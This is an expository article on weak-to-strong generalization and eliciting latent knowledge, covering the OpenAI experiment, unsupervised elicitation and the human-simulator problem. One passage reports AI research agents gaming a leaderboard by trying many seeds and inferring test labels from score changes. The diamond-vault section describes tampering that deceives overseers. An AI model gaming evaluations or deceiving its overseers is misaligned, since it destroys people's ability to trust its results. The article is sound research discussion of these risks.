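# Evidence that would tell apart the optimistic and pessimistic readings of weak-to-strong elicitation

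## The weak-to-strong experiment and the question it leaves open

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable AI model trained on a less capable model's flawed labels to become more accurate than its teacher. A label is the answer that accompanies a training example, such as "correct" or "incorrect" beside a proposed answer to a science question. Researchers at OpenAI reported the effect in December 2023. It matters because people may become the less capable teachers. If strong models reliably overcome the errors of weak teachers, people might get dependable answers from models that know more than any human does. Researchers disagree about whether the experiments support that hope, and much of the disagreement is about what the strong models had learned before the experiments began.

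### Training, and the people who judge it

A language model such as GPT-4 gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word fragment in an enormous body of text by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output). Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Chatbot developers combine all three in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

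This works as long as the people can tell good responses from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the experiment, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A reviewer who cannot follow the code cannot judge whether it does what the user asked, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. Developers can still train on the reviewer's judgments, but some of those judgments will be wrong. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), calls people in this position "weak supervisors".

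The problem is hard to study in advance because nobody in 2023 had a broadly superhuman model to experiment on. Collin Burns added, in a talk also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), that even with such a model, nobody would have known how to measure its alignment. So the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one. The researchers have the correct answers, so they can score the results.

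### The design

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had gone through pretraining only. They spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, so the largest had used something like ten million times as much computation as the smallest. (A "GPT-2-level" model in this literature is a small member of that family with roughly the ability of GPT-2. The historical GPT-2 took no part.)

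Most of the work used 22 public datasets of language tasks, covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects. The team turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice science question, for example, becomes several items, each of which pairs the question with one candidate answer, and the model has to judge whether that answer is right. The two classes are balanced, so guessing scores 50%. The procedure for each dataset then has three steps:

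1. **Weak supervisor.** The researchers split the training data in half and fine-tune a small model on one half, using the correct labels. The small model then labels the other half. Its labels are probabilities, and a good many of them point the wrong way.
2. **Strong student.** They fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels. The correct labels play no part in this step.
3. **Strong ceiling.** They fine-tune another copy of the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy stands for "everything the strong model knows" about the task.

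The main measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between weak supervisor and strong ceiling that the strong student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the strong student 72% and the strong ceiling 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and the student has covered 12 of them, so the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. Because PGR is a ratio, the raw accuracies also matter. A student at 61%, between a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, has a PGR of 0.5 even though it beats its supervisor by only one percentage point. Researchers still use the scale. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment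 Researchers* (2026), AI agents raised the PGR for one pair of small models to 0.97.

Training in step 2 penalizes the student for every departure from the weak labels, even where those labels are wrong. With unlimited data, it ought to produce a perfect copy of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. Burns said in the talk that the outcome had seemed unclear beforehand. It is natural for a strong model to output what it knows, but equally natural for a model trained to imitate its supervisor to copy the supervisor's answers.

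### What the experiment found

The students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. On the language tasks, plain fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students. Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor. In their detailed results, however, the median share of the gap recovered across the 22 tasks was about 25% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. The two figures are not very consistent, and the lower one is probably the better guide to the hardest case.

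Students picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. They often agreed with the supervisor more frequently than the supervisor was right, which can only happen if they share some of its errors. Accuracy also tended to rise early in training and then fall as the student began to fit the errors. If the researchers had been able to stop training at the best moment, PGR on the language tasks would have been about 15 percentage points higher. Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones, even though a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives.

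These observations suggested a remedy: make it cheaper for the student to disagree. A loss is the quantity that training drives down, and in plain fine-tuning it measures only the mismatch between the student's prediction and the weak label. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a second term, which pulls the student towards a firmer version of its own prediction:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)$$

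Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the student gives to "correct" for item $x$, $f_w(x)$ is the weak label, and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own probability rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, the standard measure of mismatch between a prediction and a target. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The cut-off for rounding is set for each batch so that half of the items are labeled "correct", which relies on knowing that the classes are balanced.

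This trains the student towards a weighted average of the weak label and its own rounded prediction. If the weak label for an item is 0.4, leaning towards "incorrect", and the student's own probability is 0.8, plain fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 0.4. With $\alpha$ at 0.75 and the student's prediction rounded up to 1, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so training moves the student slightly further from the weak label.

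The confidence loss raised the median PGR for the smallest supervisor and the largest student from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to Burns's talk, a supervisor with roughly 60% accuracy produced a student with over 80%. OpenAI placed the result between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in ability. But the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for small students, and on some datasets it helped little or hurt performance.

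Results on chess were more mixed. The models had to find the best first move in puzzles from lichess.org, given a written list of the moves so far. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was modest. It also fell as the student grew, the reverse of the trend on the language tasks. Bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises a larger one again, improved the chess results. It helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

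Results were poorest on reward modelling, the task closest to what developers actually do when they align a chatbot. The models had to predict which of two responses a human rater had preferred, using OpenAI's own ChatGPT data. Plain fine-tuning recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, and the confidence loss did not fix this. Extra training on predicting the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the ideal point brought it to between 30% and 40%, but finding that point requires the correct labels, which a real weak supervisor would not have. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

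### Elicitation and teaching

Burns and colleagues argue that the student can outdo its teacher because the teacher has very little to teach it. A model that can write complicated code should already represent internally whether the code does what the user asked, so the weak labels only have to indicate which of the many things it represents is the one to report. Getting a model to use or report knowledge it already has is called elicitation. The forum essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares the strong model to a student with a textbook full of typos. A student who considers only grammatical sentences cannot learn the misprints, and ends up learning something close to the corrected text.

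From the outside, elicitation and teaching are hard to tell apart. Both raise accuracy, and both can start from the same poor performance, because an ability that the model has but does not display looks exactly like an ability it lacks. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to count information instead. Go through the training examples in order and record, before each update, how many bits the model would need to encode the correct label. A label that the model already expects costs little and a surprising one costs a lot. Then compare each cost with the average cost per label for the finished model on new examples, and add up the differences:

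$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\text{cost of label } i \text{ before update } i \;-\; \text{average cost for the finished model}\big]$$

The total is the excess description length, roughly the amount of useful information the model took from the training data. Suppose two models start by guessing between two answers, at 1 bit per label, and both finish at 0.2 bits. The first reaches 0.2 bits after 10 examples and has absorbed about 8 bits, while the second improves evenly over 5,000 examples and has absorbed about 2,000. Their final accuracy could be identical, but the first model can hardly have learned a new skill from 8 bits.

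Measurements on real models fit this picture. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning and reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, with a single example sometimes being enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, too few to store much new knowledge, recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

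Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that weak-to-strong generalization draws on what the student learned in pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they repeated the experiment on hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early snapshots failed to surpass their supervisors, but students from later snapshots succeeded, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. Their mathematical analysis of a simplified setting suggests that pretraining helps by putting the model close enough to the truth for the signal in the weak labels to outweigh their bias. The student then improves until that bias stops it. In the same setting, a strong model that starts from random parameters makes no progress even with correct labels. Other theorists have derived weak-to-strong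 generalization without any pretraining under special assumptions, so pretraining is not logically required, but it seems to account for most of the effect in language models.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove something similar for a small two-layer network. Their student starts with the low-dimensional region of its internal space where the relevant feature lies, but not the feature's exact direction, which the weak labels supply. The number of training steps grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, where $s$ is the dimension of that region, and does not depend on the much larger input dimension. For $s = 100$, that is on the order of a thousand steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, whether the input has ten thousand dimensions or a million.

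Both analyses assume that pretraining has already brought the student near the answer. The mathematics is the same whether the student saw the answer in text people wrote or worked out something that nobody had written down.

### Two readings of the same numbers

On the optimistic reading, the source of the knowledge matters little. The weak labels identify a concept, such as whether a statement is true, and the strong model applies it as far as its own knowledge allows. People could therefore do what the GPT-2-level supervisor did. They would label questions they can answer reasonably well, with some mistakes, and the model would then accurately answer questions whose answers no one knows. Burns and colleagues are more cautious, but they think that with much more progress, weak supervisors might reliably elicit knowledge from much stronger models, at least on some key tasks.

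The pessimistic reading depends on where the strong models' knowledge came from. They had processed a great deal of human writing on these kinds of task (a problem known as pretraining leakage), and the weak labels elicited what people had already put into words. The essay on typos and textbooks concludes that the method's ceiling is roughly the best of what the pretraining data contains, which in many fields means top human performance. Beyond that point, the same training would produce what a person would say, especially since future models will probably represent human errors more readily than GPT-4 represented those of a small model (imitation saliency). *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) adopts two terms for this worry from 2021 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues. A "direct translator" reports what the model itself represents as true, while a "human simulator" reports what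 a human judge would conclude from the evidence they have.

The 2023 results cannot decide between these readings because calculating PGR requires a strong ceiling, which in turn requires correct labels, and those exist only where somebody can supply them. In the language datasets, people already had the answers. In reward modelling, the "correct" label was a human preference. The chess puzzles came from a website where human players solve them. On a school-level science question, a direct translator gives the right answer because it represents the answer as right, and a simulator of a well-informed human gives the same answer because a well-informed human would. Either one could reach the ceiling, so even a PGR of 1 on every task would not show which reading is correct.

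The experiment ruled out the simple possibility that a strong model just copies its supervisor, since a perfect copy of the GPT-2-level model would have recovered none of the performance gap. On the pessimistic reading, however, a student can correct a small model's errors by drawing on what people know, but it has no such knowledge to draw on when people in general make the same errors. The two readings make different predictions only about questions that people cannot answer or answer wrongly, and nobody had the labels to train a strong ceiling on those questions.

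## The optimistic reading: weak supervision can bring out what people do not know

The optimistic reading depends on the claim that a sufficiently capable model already distinguishes true statements from false ones, including some that no person could check. If so, people might need only flawed labels on questions they can answer to show the model that they want it to report the truth. Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the OpenAI experiment, describes this plan in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*.

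### Why a few flawed labels might be enough

A thought experiment gives one reason to think that a model trained to predict human writing would keep track of truths no human knows. Suppose a text contains fifty questions too hard for any person, each followed by the correct answer, and then a fifty-first question. If the model can work out such answers at all, its best prediction is another correct one, because all the earlier answers were correct. But to recognize that pattern, the model has to represent whether each answer is true. Almost no real text is like this, so pretraining may do little to train the model to track truth in this way.

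A second argument is that a model probably tracks only a few properties resembling truth across all kinds of statement, such as whether the statement is true and whether people would believe it. Choosing between them takes only a few bits of information, which even labels with many errors can supply. These two properties should also behave differently on very hard questions. People would have no idea of the answer, so the probability that they would believe a given statement should be around 50%, while a model that has worked out the answer should be confident. This difference helps less on questions where people are confidently wrong.

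*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this division of labor. In its simplified network, the task requires an easy skill specific to that task and a hard skill that the student has from pretraining but the teacher cannot learn. The student learns the easy skill from the teacher's imperfect labels and keeps the hard one. However, too much training on those labels can make the student forget the hard skill.

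Burns and colleagues list three properties that the right generalization should have and that researchers may be able to measure without correct answers. It should disagree with the supervisor where the supervisor is wrong, it should not require large changes to the model's parameters, and it should be consistent, logically and across different ways of asking the same question. The auxiliary confidence loss relies on the first property, and much later work on the other two.

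Leike relies on weak labels for only part of the gap between human-level and superhuman models. He guesses that the superhuman models he wants to align would have used up to about 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of human-level ones, a narrower range than the ten-million-fold one in the OpenAI experiment. In his rough breakdown, plain weak-to-strong training covers only a factor of ten, and other methods cover the rest. He calls using weak-to-strong training where nobody can check the answers a "leap of faith on generalization", and says he is not a fan of taking it. He would instead add consistency checks until only a truthful model, or one that lies with extraordinary consistency, could pass them all.

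### What students do with wrong labels

The larger students in the OpenAI experiment copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than the smaller ones did. If strong models tended to imitate their supervisors, the larger students should have copied more. Burns and colleagues found this without stopping training early, and the result also held when they measured the students' probabilities instead of their yes-or-no answers.

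The confidence loss widened the separation. In a few of the settings where it worked best, students matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels they had trained on, so they had learned the concept behind the labels better than the labels themselves. For example, suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 items. A student that is right on 65 of those 70, and on 25 of the 30 the supervisor got wrong, is 90% accurate but agrees with the supervisor only 70% of the time (the 65 items plus 5 shared mistakes).

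This is probably the best evidence for the optimists in the main experiment, but it depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that weak-to-strong generalization works only if the student is not too good at fitting its training labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* sorts earlier theoretical explanations by what restrains or favors the student: greater capacity than the teacher, heavier or different regularization (penalties that discourage a close fit), or stopping training early. The 2026 paper also cites large-scale experiments in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the effect, even when the student was far more capable than the teacher.

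Burns and colleagues tested, in a simplified setting, how the type of error affects generalization. Some weak labels contained random mistakes, which a student cannot predict. Others came from weak models that used a subset of the strong model's internal features, so a student could reproduce their mistakes exactly. Students generalized better when the errors were hard to imitate, though the confidence loss could still help when they were easy to imitate. Human errors are probably closer to the kind that is easy to imitate, which is why imitation saliency is a concern.

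Human supervisors will also tend to be right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones, and experiments that imitate this have had mixed results. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones, rating difficulty by how human players had fared. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat above the level of their training data, up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, the training didn't help or made them slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. The chess result is a concern for optimists because they plan to go from questions people can answer to questions they cannot.

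### Reading the truth off the student

Another result concerns how weak labels change a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from these activations. If a simple probe can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the distinction must be fairly prominent in the activations. Researchers call this prominence salience.

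Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the last layer of the strong model and averaged the results over a subset of the language tasks. With correct labels, a probe on the original model reached 72% accuracy, and fine-tuning the entire model reached 82%. They also fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on it with correct labels. This probe reached 78%, which closes 60% of the gap, and was clearly more accurate than the weakly trained model's own answers.

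So training on partly wrong labels made the right answers easier to extract from the model's activations. This is what should happen on the optimistic reading if the labels bring out a concept the model already has. The student's outputs still reproduced some of the supervisor's errors, but the final probe recovered more accurate answers from its activations. However, a weak supervisor could not have trained that probe, because doing so required correct labels. The tasks were also again ones to which people know the answers.

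### A student that had never seen a label

The obvious objection to this evidence is pretraining leakage, since the language models had read people's answers to similar questions. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a small experiment on images. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The strong students were DINO models, which had been pretrained on images alone, without labels or captions, and had never been trained on a classification task.

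AlexNet labeled 40,000 images from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs sorted into categories such as dog breeds and vehicles. The researchers froze the DINO models and trained only a linear probe on top of each, using AlexNet's labels. They tested the probes on another 10,000 images.

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
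| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly beat their supervisor. The better one gained 7.6 percentage points, although it had a larger gap to close and recovered a smaller share of it. DINO had never seen the category labels, so it cannot have been repeating answers it had read. It had grouped similar images together by itself, and AlexNet's labels mostly attached names to the groups.

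This is good evidence that weak labels can elicit knowledge a model worked out without human answers, so the strictest form of the pessimistic reading, that the model must have seen people do the task, is wrong at least for images. But people invented these categories and can recognize them in a photograph, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people cannot see the structure the model has found. It is also a single small test with two students.

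### Doing without the supervisor

If the labels add so little, it might be possible to drop them. Unsupervised elicitation tries to bring out what a model knows using only properties such as the consistency of its answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). The model labels a set of examples itself, and the algorithm looks for the most coherent set of labels.

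The score for a set of labels $D$ has two parts:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labeled examples}\big) \;-\; I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example $x_i$, the researchers show the pretrained model all the other examples with their labels and record the probability it gives to the label $y_i$. The sum is high when the model can easily predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all express a single concept the model understands. The second part, $I(D)$, counts logical contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem correct. Without it, the algorithm could get a good score by giving every example the same label. The weight $\alpha$ usually starts at 50.

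Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labelings. The labeling that favors both honesty and correct code is the easiest for the model to predict, because all its labels follow from the model's idea of harmlessness. Suppose the model gives each of the four labels a probability of 0.9 under this labeling, and 0.5 under a labeling that favors only one of them. With $\alpha$ at 50, the scores are about −21 and −139, so the first labeling scores much higher.

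Trying every possible labeling of thousands of examples would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or return to an old one, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. Repair any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.

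The fourth step, borrowed from simulated annealing, lets the search escape early mistakes. Labeling an example takes about two to four iterations on average. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it produced, or put them in its prompt.

They tested the method on Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta. The tasks were checking solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies (Alpaca). A fourth task, on the gender of authors, needs separate discussion. The table gives test accuracy after training on labels from three sources.

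| Task | Benchmark's own labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (one human rater per item) | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Author gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

Wen and colleagues write that they were very skeptical at first. They reran the experiments with the correct labels removed from the files, and one of them replicated the findings on a different model with separate code. Without logical consistency, the algorithm's results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, but on Alpaca it almost always ended up giving every example the same label. An earlier method that relied on consistency alone reached 63% on TruthfulQA, so consistency is not enough by itself.

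The coherence of labels also matters apart from their accuracy. When the researchers replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, performance dropped. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same when they used ICM to predict the opinions of people in different countries and political groups. Coherent labels did about eight points better on two opinion surveys with accuracy held constant. But ICM helped least with groups that they think are poorly represented in the pretraining text, and it brought no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia. This fits the idea that ICM organizes what people have written, and it suggests that coherence cannot make up for material missing from the pretraining text.

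ICM also fails when the concept is not salient. Wen and colleagues invented a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem does not single out the sun. A few human-labeled examples would presumably have revealed the rule, which coherence alone cannot do. The method may also settle on the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that every method tested lost accuracy when some other feature was more salient than truth.

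### Guessing the gender of an author

The author-gender task is ICM's most direct test of whether elicitation can do better than its human judges. Wen and colleagues took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, from a collection in which the bloggers had stated their gender. The model had to pick the post more likely to be the man's. For comparison, the researchers hired five annotators, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, who labeled 48 training pairs and 100 test pairs.

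The annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs, where guessing would give 50%. ICM reached about 80%, practically the same as training on the correct answers. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did much worse. With 100 test pairs, the annotators' 60% could easily be off by five percentage points, but that would not explain the 20-point gap between them and ICM.

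This result supports the optimistic reading. The people could barely do the task, but the model could, and ICM elicited almost all of that ability without any correct labels. This shows that elicitation can sometimes produce better judgments than the people available to supervise.

The result is weaker evidence about knowledge that nobody has. Gender is an ordinary human concept, and the researchers named it in the task. Many bloggers mention a husband, a wife or a pregnancy, so a model that reads enough of them can learn which topics and turns of phrase go with which gender. The blog collection comes from a 2006 study of how age and gender affect blogging, so researchers had been analyzing such differences for almost two decades. People as a group had produced all of this information, although five annotators reading a few posts could not use it. The model's advantage was in combining many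 weak cues. That ability is superhuman and possibly important, but a pessimist can accept it without expecting the same method to work on questions whose answers are not scattered through human writing.

Wen and colleagues say they could not inspect Llama's training data, but they give reasons to doubt that the model had memorized the test questions. For example, its accuracy on the three standard benchmarks was often close to chance before any elicitation. This addresses memorization, but not the broader problem that people have written a great deal about the same kinds of question.

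### Training a chatbot on its own judgments

The same team also tried ICM at a commercial scale. They had the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant's scores matched those of one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though they were higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

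The reward models themselves are less encouraging. The one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the ICM version. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models were close to chance, while the human-supervised one reached 66%. In an earlier trial with a smaller model, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the ICM reward model beat its human-supervised counterpart. Human labels therefore mattered more with the larger model, whereas optimists would expect them to matter less as models improve. The researchers predict, perhaps rightly, that this trend will reverse once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks in question.

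### Automated search for better methods

Poor results with plain fine-tuning may be due more to the method than to the limits of what a weak supervisor can achieve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested how much room there was for improvement by having AI agents look for better methods. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters, a strong one with 4 billion, and a set of human preferences between chatbot responses. The agents proposed methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

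Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method also worked on tasks it had not been developed for, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

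Several of the successful methods follow the optimists' argument closely, treating the weak supervisor as one unreliable source of evidence among others. One, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a direction in the strong model's activations that gives consistent judgments when the two responses swap places, then relies on the weak labels that agree with it. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own predictions, and trains on the corrected probabilities.

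The figure of 0.97 is much weaker evidence about superhuman models than it appears. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR, so the correct labels guided the search even though the agents never saw them directly. Some agents exploited this. They tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, or worked out the labels of individual test items by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says it disqualified the entries that relied on cheating. But even the agents that didn't cheat relied on correct labels to guide their search. On the main task those labels were human preferences, so a perfect result would have shown only that the student had recovered what people think.

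The team then used Anthropic's production system to try the method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4. Performance improved by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The researchers attribute this to how they asked the model for its opinion, a forced choice between A and B that produced only faint preferences. They tried only one method, so the result is not strong evidence against the approach, but it suggests that the earlier large gains came partly from peculiarities of the two small models and their data.

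### What optimists should expect from other tests

If the optimistic reading is right, the share of the gap that weak supervision recovers should not collapse when the strong model passes human level. The reading also implies a prediction for each kind of test that might improve on the 2023 experiment.

| Kind of test | What should happen if the optimistic reading is right |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of future events | A model trained on human forecasters' probabilities becomes more accurate than they are, including where it disagrees with them. |
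| Results of unfinished research | A model trained on experts' guesses predicts results that surprise the experts. |
| Questions on which most people are wrong | A model trained on labels that contain popular errors still gives the correct answer. |
| Models trained only on old texts | The model favors claims that people of the time doubted and later researchers confirmed. |
| Narrow superhuman systems, such as chess programs | Labels from much weaker players bring out most of the system's strength. |
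| Skills learned through reinforcement learning | Weak labels elicit them about as well as knowledge from human text. |

A failure on one of these tests would count against the optimistic reading only if the model had the relevant knowledge. If a model cannot predict an election, for example, a weak supervisor cannot elicit a good prediction from it. Even when the model has the knowledge, optimists can blame the elicitation method, as the Anthropic team did with Sonnet 4. That defense is reasonable after one attempt with a crude method, but it would become harder to accept if better methods kept failing on models that demonstrably knew the answers.

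## The pessimistic reading: weak supervision brings out only what people could have said

Pessimists accept that weak labels can lead a strong model to a concept it already has, but they doubt that the concept will be truth. Labels that people supply also fit the concept of what people believe, and a model that uses that concept will give human answers wherever people are wrong or ignorant. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by the non-profit Alignment Research Center two years before the OpenAI experiment. They named the problem after the goal of getting a model to report what it has worked out about things its users cannot observe.

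### The diamond in the vault

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owner watches the diamond through a camera. The system controls a lot of machinery, and many of the action sequences it could carry out are too complicated for a person to follow. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches possible sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

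Some of these sequences protect the diamond. Others swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. People would rate all the predicted videos equally highly. But the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not predict what a doctored camera will show.

The owner wants to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there. The developers therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly about situations nobody can follow. This is close to the optimists' plan for weak supervision, except that the labels contain no mistakes.

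Christiano and colleagues point out that this training could produce either a direct translator or a human simulator. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, for instance, a direct translator finds the diamond in that representation and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions, and infers what a person would conclude from them.

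| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera undetectably | A diamond | Yes | No |

The developers can train only on honest videos and obvious thefts, because their labelers would mislabel the undetectable theft. The two reporters agree on those examples and so have the same loss.

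The example shows a weakness in one of the optimists' arguments. Choosing between truth and human belief may take only a few bits of information, but human labels are a poor source of them. The labels fit both options equally well when people are right, and fit human belief better when people are wrong. The deciding information has to come from elsewhere, such as consistency checks or a tendency of neural networks to learn one of the two more readily.

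### Why the simulator may be easier to learn

Suppose people label 1,000 situations and get 30 of them wrong in a way that a model can learn to predict. A perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 970, so training on those labels favors the simulator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into a theorem. They represent the model, its environment and its evaluator in a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. The two coincide for a capable enough model with enough information. The evaluator rewards the answer it considers most probable. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" model is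 an evaluation simulator, their broader term for a human simulator.

A robustly capable model is one that earns the highest possible expected reward in all the circumstances the theorem covers. The students in the OpenAI experiment did not come close to that standard. Their supervisors made many learnable mistakes, but the students still corrected a good share of them, probably because they trained only briefly on a limited number of labels. The theorem therefore describes what would happen if a model fit flawed labels perfectly, and developers can stop training well before that point.

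Training only on questions where people are certain to be right, as an optimist might also propose, may still produce an evaluation simulator. A second theorem from Friedl and colleagues shows that this can happen when the evaluator never errs during training but would err in some other circumstances. In their example, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts, all of them correct. It could learn to predict either whether code works or what the engineer would decide, and the difference would appear only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

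This second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training may produce a simulator, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. It covers only training strategies that don't favor any model over others that do equally well in training, whereas real training does favor some solutions over others. The proofs also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so they don't address the difficulty of translating between different ways of thinking.

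Optimists have a good argument that real training favors a direct translator over a human simulator. A simulator has to contain an entire model of how people reason from evidence, whereas a translator only has to locate a few concepts. If training favors simple solutions, or if developers penalize complexity, the result should be a translator.

Christiano and colleagues considered this argument and found a counterexample. The simulator's complexity depends only on how people understand the world, but the translator's also depends on how the predictor represents it. If the question is how many people are in a room, and the predictor represents the room as solid objects, the translation is short. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the translation gets longer with each layer, and eventually it may be simpler to simulate a person. They concede that the example is not very realistic,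 but add that existing neural networks are already complicated enough inside to make translation quite complex.

The argument from simplicity is probably even weaker for language models. It includes the complexity of learning to model human reasoning from scratch, but a language model has already learned most of this by predicting human writing. Fine-tuning then only has to elicit what people would say, just as on the optimistic reading it only has to elicit what is true.

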